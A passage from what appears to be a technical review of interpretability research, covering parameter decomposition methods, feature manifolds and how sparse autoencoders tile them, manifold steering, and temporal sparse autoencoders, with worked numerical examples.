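- Minimality: the network should need few components for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, adds up only the top k, and runs the network with that sum as its weights. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
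- Simplicity: each component should contain as little machinery as possible. The loss approximates the total rank of the weight matrices in the active components.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix reads the strength of its input along one direction and writes the result along another, so it is the smallest possible step of linear computation. If components did not have to be simple, the whole network could count as a single component that is perfectly faithful and minimal.

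Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they had an idea of the right answer. One was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features in two dimensions. Each of the five columns in its first weight matrix maps one feature into the plane, so the columns are the natural components. APD recovered their directions almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but its components were about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisations, such as singular value decomposition, could not have recovered all five columns, because they find at most two components in a matrix of rank two.

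Another network had to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although every neuron contributed to several functions. Switching off half the components hardly changed the output as long as the component for the active function remained. But some components also contained part of a second function. APD gave similar but less clean results when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

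APD required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, especially k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore replaced the simplicity penalty with the restriction that every piece be a rank-one matrix in a single layer. Researchers can later group the pieces that work together. For each input, a small network estimates the causal importance of each piece, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece with g = 0 must therefore be removable in full or in part. A further penalty keeps g low, so that SPD marks a piece as important only when the network needs it.

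SPD recovered the five columns with almost no shrinkage. It also passed a test for feature splitting, in which Bushnaq and colleagues added a matrix that copied its two-dimensional input to the middle of the network. A transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate a layer's input-output function, could keep adding more specialised latents for such a layer. SPD found only two pieces because its pieces must add up to the original matrix, which has rank two.

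The two methods gave different decompositions of the network that computes 100 functions. APD divided its output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that were nearly always active together, which the team interpreted as one mechanism of rank 50. The team had not been sure in advance which answer was right, but they believe APD's was wrong because of a poor choice of k. When they set SPD's own penalty on importance too high, however, it also divided the matrix into roughly one piece per function, and the reconstruction was worse. So even in a network built for the purpose, "the simplest mechanisms" depended on the weight given to minimality relative to the other demands.

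### From toy networks to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The paper decomposed all 24 weight matrices apart from the embeddings, which convert between tokens and activations. Of the 38,912 pieces it allowed, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average 205 mattered for each token.

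Their method, VPD, adds a second simplicity term to the restriction to rank one, because one rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated mechanisms, for example when several read from the same direction and are never active together. The new term penalises each use of a piece more heavily the more often the network uses that piece. If a piece is fully important on n inputs, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). For one piece that matters on 8 inputs, this gives 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two pieces that matter on 4 inputs each give a total of 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6, so the term favours splitting the piece.

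On its own, such a preference could lead to the same excess as sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate low-rank component for every input in the data, each chosen to produce the correct output for that input alone. One last component makes the total equal the original weights and counts as unimportant on every input. This decomposition reproduces every output, but it is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works.

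VPD excludes the lookup table by requiring that the unimportant components be removable in any combination, not just all at once. The table fails this requirement because adding its other components back in would disrupt the output. Trying every combination is impossible, so VPD tests random ones and searches for those that disrupt the output most.

The decomposition of the language model was only partly faithful. With all pieces switched on, the decomposed model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. With only the pieces that VPD marked as important, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after about 8–12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also found sets of supposedly unimportant pieces that matter a great deal when removed together. After 20 steps of search, the outputs differed from the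 original model's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is the right goal. A network's unused parts can produce slight interference, and someone searching hard enough could combine enough of it to change the output. Requiring robustness even to this would rule out short descriptions that are accurate in nearly every case of interest. The researchers have not settled how much robustness is enough, so the trade-off between brevity and faithfulness is still a matter of judgement.

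They also accept that VPD shortens the list of weights used on each input, whereas researchers want a short description of the computation, including the non-linear steps in which pieces interact. A short list of weights can still require a long description, because a few simple pieces may interact in a complicated way. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they conclude that nobody has a general measure of how simple a mechanism is.

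Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to larger models by relaxing its requirements. Their method, ASPD, trains an SAE alongside the weight components, and each SAE latent switches one component on or off. The active components must reproduce a weight matrix's output on real activations. ASPD drops the requirements that components add up to the matrix and withstand arbitrary removals, because the team found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects.

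The team decomposed one weight matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, and all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small. To test whether the Qwen components were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another. It picked out the odd text 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% by chance. VPD may have been at a disadvantage, since it was designed and tuned for a much smaller model. The test also measures how easy components are to recognise, which is weak evidence about whether the network computes with them. ASPD doesn't require components to add up to the weights, the constraint that stopped SPD from splitting features. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework.

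### Reasons to expect simplicity

A short explanation is easier to use than a long one, which is a good reason to prefer it but doesn't make it more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the stronger claim that simplicity is a sign of truth. For that claim to hold for a neural network, training would have to produce simple mechanisms.

Evidence suggests that networks favour simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so if each were equally likely, a random sample of any practical size would almost never contain the same one twice. But when the team chose the weights at random, some functions appeared repeatedly, and these tended to be those whose output tables compress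 well, so the bias exists before any training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found a similar tendency during training. At first, a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned, and more complex behaviour came later.

Under the two-part definition of description length, a learner should switch from a simple feature to a complex one when the complex feature saves more bits in error correction than it adds in description. Suppose a simple feature takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error to correct per training example, while a complex feature takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per example. The totals for n examples are 100 + 0.5n and 1,100 + 0.1n bits, so the simple feature gives the shorter message below 2,500 examples and the complex one does above that. On this account, a preference for simplicity is compatible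 with complex features in a network trained on a vast amount of text. However, the calculation describes an ideal compressor, and gradient descent may not behave like one.

This evidence concerns which outputs a network gives for which inputs. Interpretability researchers want to know how the network computes those outputs, and a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way. VPD's requirement that components add up to the network's weights is one attempt to address this problem.

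Simple features can also look more important than they are. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several properties of the same input, some simple to compute and others complex. Even after the networks had learned all the properties equally well, the simple ones accounted for more of the variance in the networks' activations. Properties learned earlier also accounted for more of the variance, even though all the properties mattered equally for the task.

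This can mislead any search that ranks features by variance. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no features along perpendicular directions, a simple one at +4 or −4 and a complex one at +1 or −1. Their variances are 16 and 1, so the simple feature accounts for 94% of the total. Principal component analysis would rank the complex feature last, and someone who kept only the largest components would discard it. An SAE has the same tendency because its squared reconstruction error also depends on variance. A dictionary with only the simple feature would give a shorter description than one with both, and it would still explain slightly more of the variance than the GPT-2 SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues used as an example.

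The network may nevertheless depend on both features for its answers. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to apply to the change in the network's output instead of the reconstruction error. A dictionary without the complex feature would then fail, because the network could no longer output the complex property.

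## Smoothness across activation space

An SAE may learn one latent for freezing weather, another for mild weather and a third for extreme heat. These could be three features, or three pieces of one feature that the network represents as a continuous scale. The SAE's loss does not favor the second description. A researcher who prefers it assumes that the network represents similar temperatures with similar activations.

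### Feature manifolds

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a continuous quantity varies, such as temperature, age or hue. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) distinguishes a manifold's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, from its ambient dimension, the dimension of the space around it. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found has an intrinsic dimension of one and an ambient dimension in the thousands. The smallest flat subspace that contains a circle has two dimensions, and the dimension of this subspace determines how many atoms an SAE needs to reconstruct the circle.

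Let θ be the quantity and f(θ) the vector that it contributes to the activation. Smoothness then consists of two claims, one about the network and one about the code:

- A small change in θ causes only a small change in f(θ), so inputs that are close in meaning have close activations.
- A good code turns a small change in the activation into a small change in z, preferably by adjusting the strengths of the same latents.

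Many studies also make the stronger claim that every point on the curve, including those between the observed values, represents a meaningful value of the quantity. Gupta and colleagues call this the continuous manifold assumption.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They do not claim that real networks fit this model, and they describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

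The standard SAE objective does not reward smoothness, and the encoder does not guarantee it. A ReLU encoder is continuous, but it may still use different latents for nearby points. A TopK encoder is not continuous. With k = 1, a tiny change in the input that shifts the encoder's values before selection from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) changes the code from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01).

### Tiling a circle

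Suppose a feature varies around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n atoms spaced evenly around it. If only one latent can be active, the error is largest halfway between two atoms, at an angle of π/n from each. The best activation there is cos(π/n), which leaves an error of sin(π/n). If two latents can be active, the two nearest atoms reconstruct every point exactly, and the L1 norm of their activations is at most 1/cos(π/n).

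| Atoms on the circle | Worst error with one active latent | Highest L1 cost with two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 128 | 0.02 | 1.0003 |

Both columns improve with every added atom, so a larger dictionary can always produce "new" features on the same curve. Halving the error takes about twice as many atoms on a curve and four times as many on a surface. Counting latents would give 8 features or 128, depending on the size of the dictionary, even though the network has one circle.

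Three atoms 120° apart could also reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active. But the L1 penalty reaches 2 halfway between atoms, so it favours many specialised atoms over a few shared ones.

Specialised atoms also give nearby points very different codes. With eight atoms and one active latent, two points just either side of the midpoint between adjacent atoms have codes with no latent in common. These codes are about 1.31 apart, almost as far as the codes of two opposite atoms, which are 1.41 apart. The codes therefore retain almost no information about which points were close together.

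Proposition 4.2 of *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a general version of this. Suppose activations lie on a smooth manifold that has local dimension m at a point x, meaning that an m-dimensional flat surface approximates it there, and an SAE with at most K active latents reconstructs the activations with low error. If K is no greater than m, some neighbourhood of x contains two points with different sets of active latents.

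This is because K fixed latents can reconstruct only points in a K-dimensional subspace, which is too small to contain the patch around x. When K equals m, this argument holds only if the manifold bends or misses the origin, since a single latent can reconstruct an entire ray from the origin.

The local dimension counts everything that can vary in the activation at once, and Lubana and colleagues found that it grows over the course of a text, so a budget of 64 latents may be too small even if it is ample for a circle. The proposition also gives no guarantee in the other direction. The right-hand column of the table shows that an SAE whose budget exceeds the local dimension can still gain from tiling.

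### How a model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) suggests what such a tiling looks like in a real network. The paper examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

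The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to account for 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still read the count from the activations after an early layer with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy isn't enough to show that the count is represented as length along a single direction.

A dictionary with 10 million latents, trained on several layers at once, had ten latents that tiled this curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three were active at most counts, and together the ten reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms. The same features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split by line width. Large dictionaries therefore do not always keep subdividing a curve as the circle example allows, perhaps because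 they can reduce their loss more by using the latents elsewhere.

Without the extra dimensions, 150 counts would have to lie along a single direction, either very far apart or too close together to distinguish. It would also be hard to compare the count with the line width, because attention heads, which move information between tokens, make comparisons by multiplying vectors. If each number were a length along one direction, a count of 42 with a width of 50 would give a product of 2,100, and so would a count of 30 with a width of 70, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40.

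When positions lie along a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of positions to line up with another. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the heads respond when the end of the line is near. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths was at most about 0.25. Afterwards it was close to 1 for matching pairs, while a random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

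One of these heads gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together distinguished the values. Later in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

Interventions supported this account. Removing the character-count subspace from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters out of 50 and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement altered only the six dimensions of the curve.

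They also inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in a format for listing code changes. Heads that usually attend to the previous line break then also attended to these characters, which disrupted the prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the count either as ten discrete features, connected to other features by circuits, or as a position on a one-dimensional manifold that the heads rotate. They consider both descriptions valid but say the first involves a "complexity tax", because it breaks a simple operation into many interactions. They still needed the discrete features to find the manifold. An earlier attempt without them had made little progress because the team was looking for the wrong quantities.

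### Capture, shattering and dilution

In the line-break study, a small group of latents gave a readable description of a manifold, but SAEs do not always learn such a group. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a manifold:

- Capture: one small group of latents, no larger than the dimension of the subspace around the manifold, reconstructs every point. All that changes along the manifold is their strengths.
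- Shattering: different latents cover different regions and are rarely active together.
- Dilution: many latents overlap, but no group small enough for capture can reconstruct the whole manifold.

The second and third are both forms of tiling. Capturing a circle around the origin takes three atoms if strengths must be non-negative, but only two if they can be negative.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder achieves capture under three main conditions. A group of k atoms must span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error must be small, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms must be below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, this limit is 1/3. Neighbouring atoms in a 32-atom tiling have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a dictionary that has already tiled the circle exceeds the limit. A trained encoder may also fall short of the ideal decoder.

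To test the three cases, the team built data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point combined a few of them. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the manifolds when about four latents were active. They shattered the manifolds when fewer were active and diluted them when more were. The best sparsity therefore depends on the manifolds' dimensions and on how many are present, and nobody knows either in advance for a language model.

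They then trained five types of SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For each of several concepts, such as temperature, colour and year, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed that concept's manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents that capture would require, which indicates dilution.

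Among the latents for calendar years, some were active once every ten years and so tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion article from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, gives a temperature example in which one latent responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both latents were labeled accurately, but it wasn't clear from the labels that they belonged to the same scale.

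Finding the latents that belong together is therefore a separate problem. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, but atoms that span a subspace can be perpendicular, and atoms that tile distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. It assigns each pair of latents a coupling that accounts for how often each is active and for their links to other latents. Capture should produce positive couplings and shattering negative ones, so a strong coupling of either sign suggests a shared manifold.

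They compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activation separated the three groups best, while the cosine similarity of the atoms failed to separate them. The test was small, and the team had used labels to choose the latents. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things obscure the pattern.

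They also compared the SAEs with one another. The atoms of different SAEs matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given manifold had very similar geometry. This could explain why repeated training runs learn different features, since many tilings describe the same curve. The similar geometry is weaker evidence that the curve is a unit of the network's computation, because any SAEs that reconstruct the same activations accurately must preserve much of the geometry of those activations.

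An informal experiment on weekdays in Gemma 2 2B has a similar limitation. It used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several later layers, and the average latents for the seven days formed a ring in calendar order. At first this ring looked much cleaner than the one in the activations, but subtracting the mean activation removed most of the difference. The experiment also seems to have used only the linear part of the encoder. A linear map turns a circle into an ellipse unless it flattens the circle, so the ring does not show that the sparse latents preserve the order of the days.

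### Steering along a curve

If a manifold matters to the network, moving an activation along it should change the output in an orderly way. A steering vector moves the activation in a straight line, which takes it off a curved manifold. On a unit circle with seven evenly spaced days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from Tuesday and Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The team averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve (a spline) through the averages. They fitted another curve to the probabilities the model normally gave to the possible answers.

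Moving an activation along the first curve shifted probability through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any of them. On weekdays, the score for how far the outputs were from the curve of normal outputs was 0.34 for the curved route and 0.93 for the straight one. Across the four tasks, the curved route did about 2.8 times better. But it had a built-in advantage, because it passed through the averages for the answers in between.

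The reverse test avoids some of this advantage. The team started from a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the search recovered the curve less well.

They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, whose position, unlike a weekday, is continuous. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred images and then a jump to the destination.

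For weekdays, the smooth transition depends on which layer is steered. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where changes in the activation affect the token probabilities fairly directly. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of spline but steered at layer 2. The output then changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, and this difference in speed grew over the later layers.

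They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest around the seven days and higher between them, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around naturally occurring activations, so this pattern suggests seven separate states. The day-name tokens account for part of the pattern, but a weaker version remained after the team excluded them. They caution that nobody knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

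A spline gives a smooth curve through any seven points, so the curve's smoothness is not evidence about the network. That evidence has to come from what happens between the points. For weekdays, the early-layer results fit the earlier evidence that the arcs between the points represent nothing.

### When a smooth code would be wrong

Fragmented features do not always need repair. The ten latents for character counts were accurate and had readable ranges, and an automated search found them without anyone specifying the quantity. A curve is a simpler description, but Gurnee and colleagues note that constructing one takes a lot of a researcher's time. Constructing a curve is also difficult for concepts without an obvious scale. For someone who only needs to detect a value or range, such as extreme heat, a latent that covers one part of the curve may be more useful than coordinates for all of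 it.

A preference for smooth codes could also distort features that are discrete. Suppose two similar inputs fall on opposite sides of a yes-or-no decision, so the correct strengths of a latent are 0 and 1. If we penalize the squared difference between the two strengths as heavily as the squared errors, the best strengths become 1/3 and 2/3. The latent would then indicate a partial decision on both inputs, even though the network made a clear decision on each.

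The line-break task contains both kinds of feature. The number of characters left changes gradually, but the decision to break the line can depend on a single character. In the "aluminum" example, the word and the full stop after it need ten characters, so they fit if ten remain but not if nine do. Gurnee and colleagues found latents that were active only when the next word would exceed the limit. Smoothing these latents would blur the boundary the model has to compute.

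Gupta and colleagues propose calling a representation continuous only if activations between the known values occur naturally and affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values would. Anyone who applies a smoothness penalty to a whole dictionary assumes that every feature meets both requirements, although weekday features seem to fail them.

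## Smoothness over the course of a text

Smoothness can also be an assumption about time. A text about cooking is still about cooking ten tokens later, whereas a comma lasts only one token. Under this assumption, a good code keeps the latents for topic, style or speaker active from token to token but allows the latents for single words to switch on and off quickly.

### Slowness as a clue

The idea comes from research on vision. When a dog runs past a camera, the brightness of each pixel changes from frame to frame, but the picture shows a dog throughout. Slow feature analysis uses this difference in speed by searching for functions of the input whose outputs change as little as possible from one moment to the next. The outputs must have a fixed variance, because otherwise a constant output would change least. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) traces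 the method to Földiák (1991) and to Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002).

Suppose two sources each switch between +1 and −1, one every ten steps and the other at every step. Both have a variance of 1, so principal component analysis cannot separate them once they are mixed. But the average squared change per step is 0.4 for the slow source, 4 for the fast one and 2.2 for an equal mixture with the same variance. Minimising this average therefore picks out the slow source. If we shuffle the steps, the average is about 2 for every such mixture and no longer distinguishes the sources. Ordinary SAEs usually train on shuffled activations, so they cannot use this difference.

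### The loss as a belief about texts

Olshausen and Field interpreted a sparsity penalty as a prior belief about the strengths in one code. Lubana and colleagues extend this interpretation to a whole text. Suppose the activation at each position t is Dzₜ plus Gaussian noise. The most probable codes are then those that minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. An SAE adds up a separate penalty λR(zₜ) for each position, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior is

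P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

Each factor depends on one position, and all the factors have the same form, so under the prior the codes in a text are independent draws from a single distribution. The number of active latents therefore has the same distribution at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth. With TopK, it is exactly k at both.

A prior that treats tokens as independent can greatly overstate the description length of a latent's activations. Suppose a latent is active on 10% of tokens, in runs that average 50 tokens. Recording whether the latent is on takes 0.47 bits per token under this prior. A code that exploits the runs needs only about 0.035 bits per token, because it uses most of its bits to record when the latent switches on or off.

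### How activations change with position

Lubana and colleagues compared this prior with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position by dividing one by the average squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts. If the activations are spread evenly over m perpendicular directions, this gives m. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They concluded that later activations contain more concepts and so need more latents.

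The estimate counts the directions used across a whole collection of texts, but a single activation may use only a few of them. Suppose every activation has exactly one active feature, out of 10 possible features at an early position and 100 at a later one. The estimate rises from 10 to 100, even though one latent per token is enough at both positions. The estimate also differs from the local dimension in Proposition 4.2, which depends on nearby activations. This measurement therefore doesn't establish that later tokens need more latents, although they may well need more because the model has more context to keep track of.

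In a second test, the team projected each activation onto the subspace spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is due to the number of vectors alone. If the variance were spread evenly over Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of it. The team included random directions as a baseline. Because the projection uses the current activation to find the best combination of earlier ones, the 80% measures how much an activation overlaps with its context, not how well the context could predict it in advance.

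The overlap is still large, and it conflicts with the idea that positions are independent. An independent prior still allows correlated codes. If the direction for cooking is present at ten tokens in a row, an SAE can activate the same latent at all ten. But the penalty is the same as for ten activations scattered over unrelated texts, so it does not favor persistence. This matters most when two codes reconstruct the text about equally well. An SAE could use one latent for cooking and another for each word, or it could use a single latent for "salt in a recipe" and another for "pan in a recipe". The second option needs half as many active latents per token, but it has no separate latent for cooking that stays active across the text.

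Luo and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs capture some of this persistence. After a latent activated, later activations still had a larger component than usual along its atom. This excess faded more slowly in natural documents than in texts assembled from sentences of different documents, so it depends partly on a continuing subject. Adding the latents from earlier tokens to the reconstruction of later ones removed part of the remaining error in natural documents, but not when the earlier latents came from the assembled texts. The atoms of ordinary SAEs therefore align with persistent information that the codes partly miss.

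### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose a design that can use the context directly. Their preprint calls it Temporal Feature Analysis, while the conference paper calls it a Temporal SAE, a name that a different design also has. It encodes each activation in two steps:

1. An attention layer compares the activation with earlier ones and forms a weighted average of their codes. This is the predictable code, p.
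2. The method subtracts Dp from the activation and encodes the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK. This is the novel code, n.

The decoder adds the predictable code p and the novel code n, and training minimises ‖x − D(p + n)‖² + λR(n), so only the novel code has to be sparse. Suppose the last few activations were all (3, 0) and the current one is (3, 1), where the first axis stands for cooking and the second for salt. Attention to the past supplies (3, 0), and the sparse code only has to represent (0, 1). The term "predictable" is slightly loose, because the current activation determines where the attention goes.

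This design still assumes independence, but now only for the novel code. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel parts of neighbouring tokens may not be independent either. For example, a surprising event in a story may bring several surprising words in a row.

The team trained the design and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text, its normalised error was 0.139, the same as for BatchTopK and slightly below the 0.144 for TopK. They then split the activations for short stories into a slow part and a fast part, each with about half of the signal's energy. The table shows how closely each code's pattern of similarities between tokens matched that of each part, on a scale from 0 to 1:

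| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The SAEs mix the two parts, and the new design separates them. However, averaging over the past smooths almost any signal, so the design alone would produce some resemblance to the slow part. A running average of an ordinary SAE's codes would therefore be a stricter comparison than the codes themselves.

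The predictable part also made up about 80% of the length of the reconstruction on web text, but explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. A vector identical at every token would add length but explain no variance, so some of the predictable part may be a constant offset that has little to do with context.

The predictable code is also hard to read. It uses about 2,000 atoms that vary along only 20 to 30 effective dimensions, so a list of active latents is a long description of something fairly simple. The attention layer is also large, adding about 1.07 billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, as calculated by Luo and colleagues. They report that the design reconstructed activations less accurately than their own under an equal training budget.

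Training can also fail. In Llama, the novel code often dominated and the predictable code went unused, until the team replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At a deeper layer, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable code never became dominant. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a model discards context it no longer needs as it prepares to output a token. If so, ordinary SAEs may have the right bias only for late layers.

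### Stories and ambiguous sentences

To test whether the predictable code follows the plot of a story, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt event changes and label the events. They subtracted the average code, which removes any constant offset, and compared the codes of pairs of tokens. In the predictable code, two tokens from the same event were much more similar than two from different events. The ordinary SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word, for instance putting every "and" together.

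In another test, the team plotted the codes for a story as a path through a three-dimensional map and scored how much the path twisted. The predictable code scored 2.8 and the SAEs scored between 87 and 1,069. But the activations themselves scored 77, so the smooth path appears only after the method removes or averages out the faster changes. The score doesn't show whether the network uses what remains as a unit.

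The team also compared 50 garden-path sentences, which lead a reader towards the wrong grammatical structure, with unambiguous versions. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" first looks like a noun but is the verb. The unambiguous version is "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable code, the similarity between the verb and the subject was nearly the same for both sets, at 0.47 and 0.44. For TopK, it was 0.09 for one set and 0.38 for the other.

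Lubana and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct structure. The evidence is weak, because a code that barely responded to grammar would be just as stable. A language model also computes its activation at "man" before it processes "the boat", so the activation cannot determine which reading is correct and can at most represent both.

Their preprint reports a more direct test, in which the team placed familiar words such as "apple" and "car" on the nodes of a small graph and listed the words visited on a random walk. After reading enough of this text, Gemma began to predict neighbours of the last word on the graph. The team then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another node. With the predictable code, Gemma's predictions changed as the graph implies for four of the nine nodes. Such edits did not work with any of the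 other codes. This is evidence that the model uses information in the predictable code, although the edit failed for most nodes.

### Other assumptions about time

Three other designs also look for persistent features, but differ in what they assume about persistence:

| Design | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | A fixed share of the latents should be similar at adjacent tokens |
| Persistent SAE | Each latent fades at its own constant rate |
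| Turn-averaged SAE | One code can describe a whole turn in a conversation |

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the latents for high-level features, such as meaning and context, and leave the rest for grammar and word choice. The high-level latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, as in a Matryoshka SAE. They also have an additional loss:

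−log [exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σ exp s(zₜ, z′)]

Here zₜ is the high-level code at token t, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the previous-token codes of every sample in the batch. The loss is low when a code is more similar to the previous token's code than to codes from other samples. With two samples, the loss is 0.31 if the similarity is 1 within a sample and 0 between samples, and 0.69 if all codes are identical. The comparison between samples therefore rules out a constant code, as the fixed variance does in slow feature analysis.

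Probes could tell which subject an exam question belonged to better from a Temporal SAE than from ordinary SAEs, and could identify parts of speech about equally well from either. But the division into fast and slow latents did not always work as intended. Luo and colleagues scored how much the latents changed over the course of a text, with lower scores meaning smoother. In Gemma, the high-level group, which was meant to be slow, scored 0.10 and the rest 0.15. In Pythia-160M, a smaller model, the high-level group changed more than the rest, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.11.

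Their Persistent SAE has no fixed groups. Each latent has a state h, which combines its previous state with its new activation a:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Training adjusts λ separately for each latent, where λ is here a rate of persistence between 0 and 0.999. Without new input, a state loses half its strength in one token if λ = 0.5 and in 69 tokens if λ = 0.99. A high λ reduces the training loss only if carrying the latent forward helps to reconstruct later activations.

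Most latents were fast, with a small tail of slow ones, and the distribution was similar across training runs. On text made by joining exam questions from different subjects, the slowest latents indicated the current subject almost as well as latents chosen using labels. Reconstruction was about as good as for ordinary SAEs. One drawback is that 400 to 500 states are non-zero at once, because the sparsity rule limits only the new activations, of which there are about 20 per token. But when Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states, reconstruction remained within the range of ordinary SAEs.

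Slow latents are also harder to label. In Gemma, automated explanations scored 0.79 for slow latents and 0.89 for fast ones. Slow latents activate relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, where a model may collect information from the preceding text. Someone who looked only at the most strongly activating tokens might therefore label a latent "comma" when it tracks the topic.

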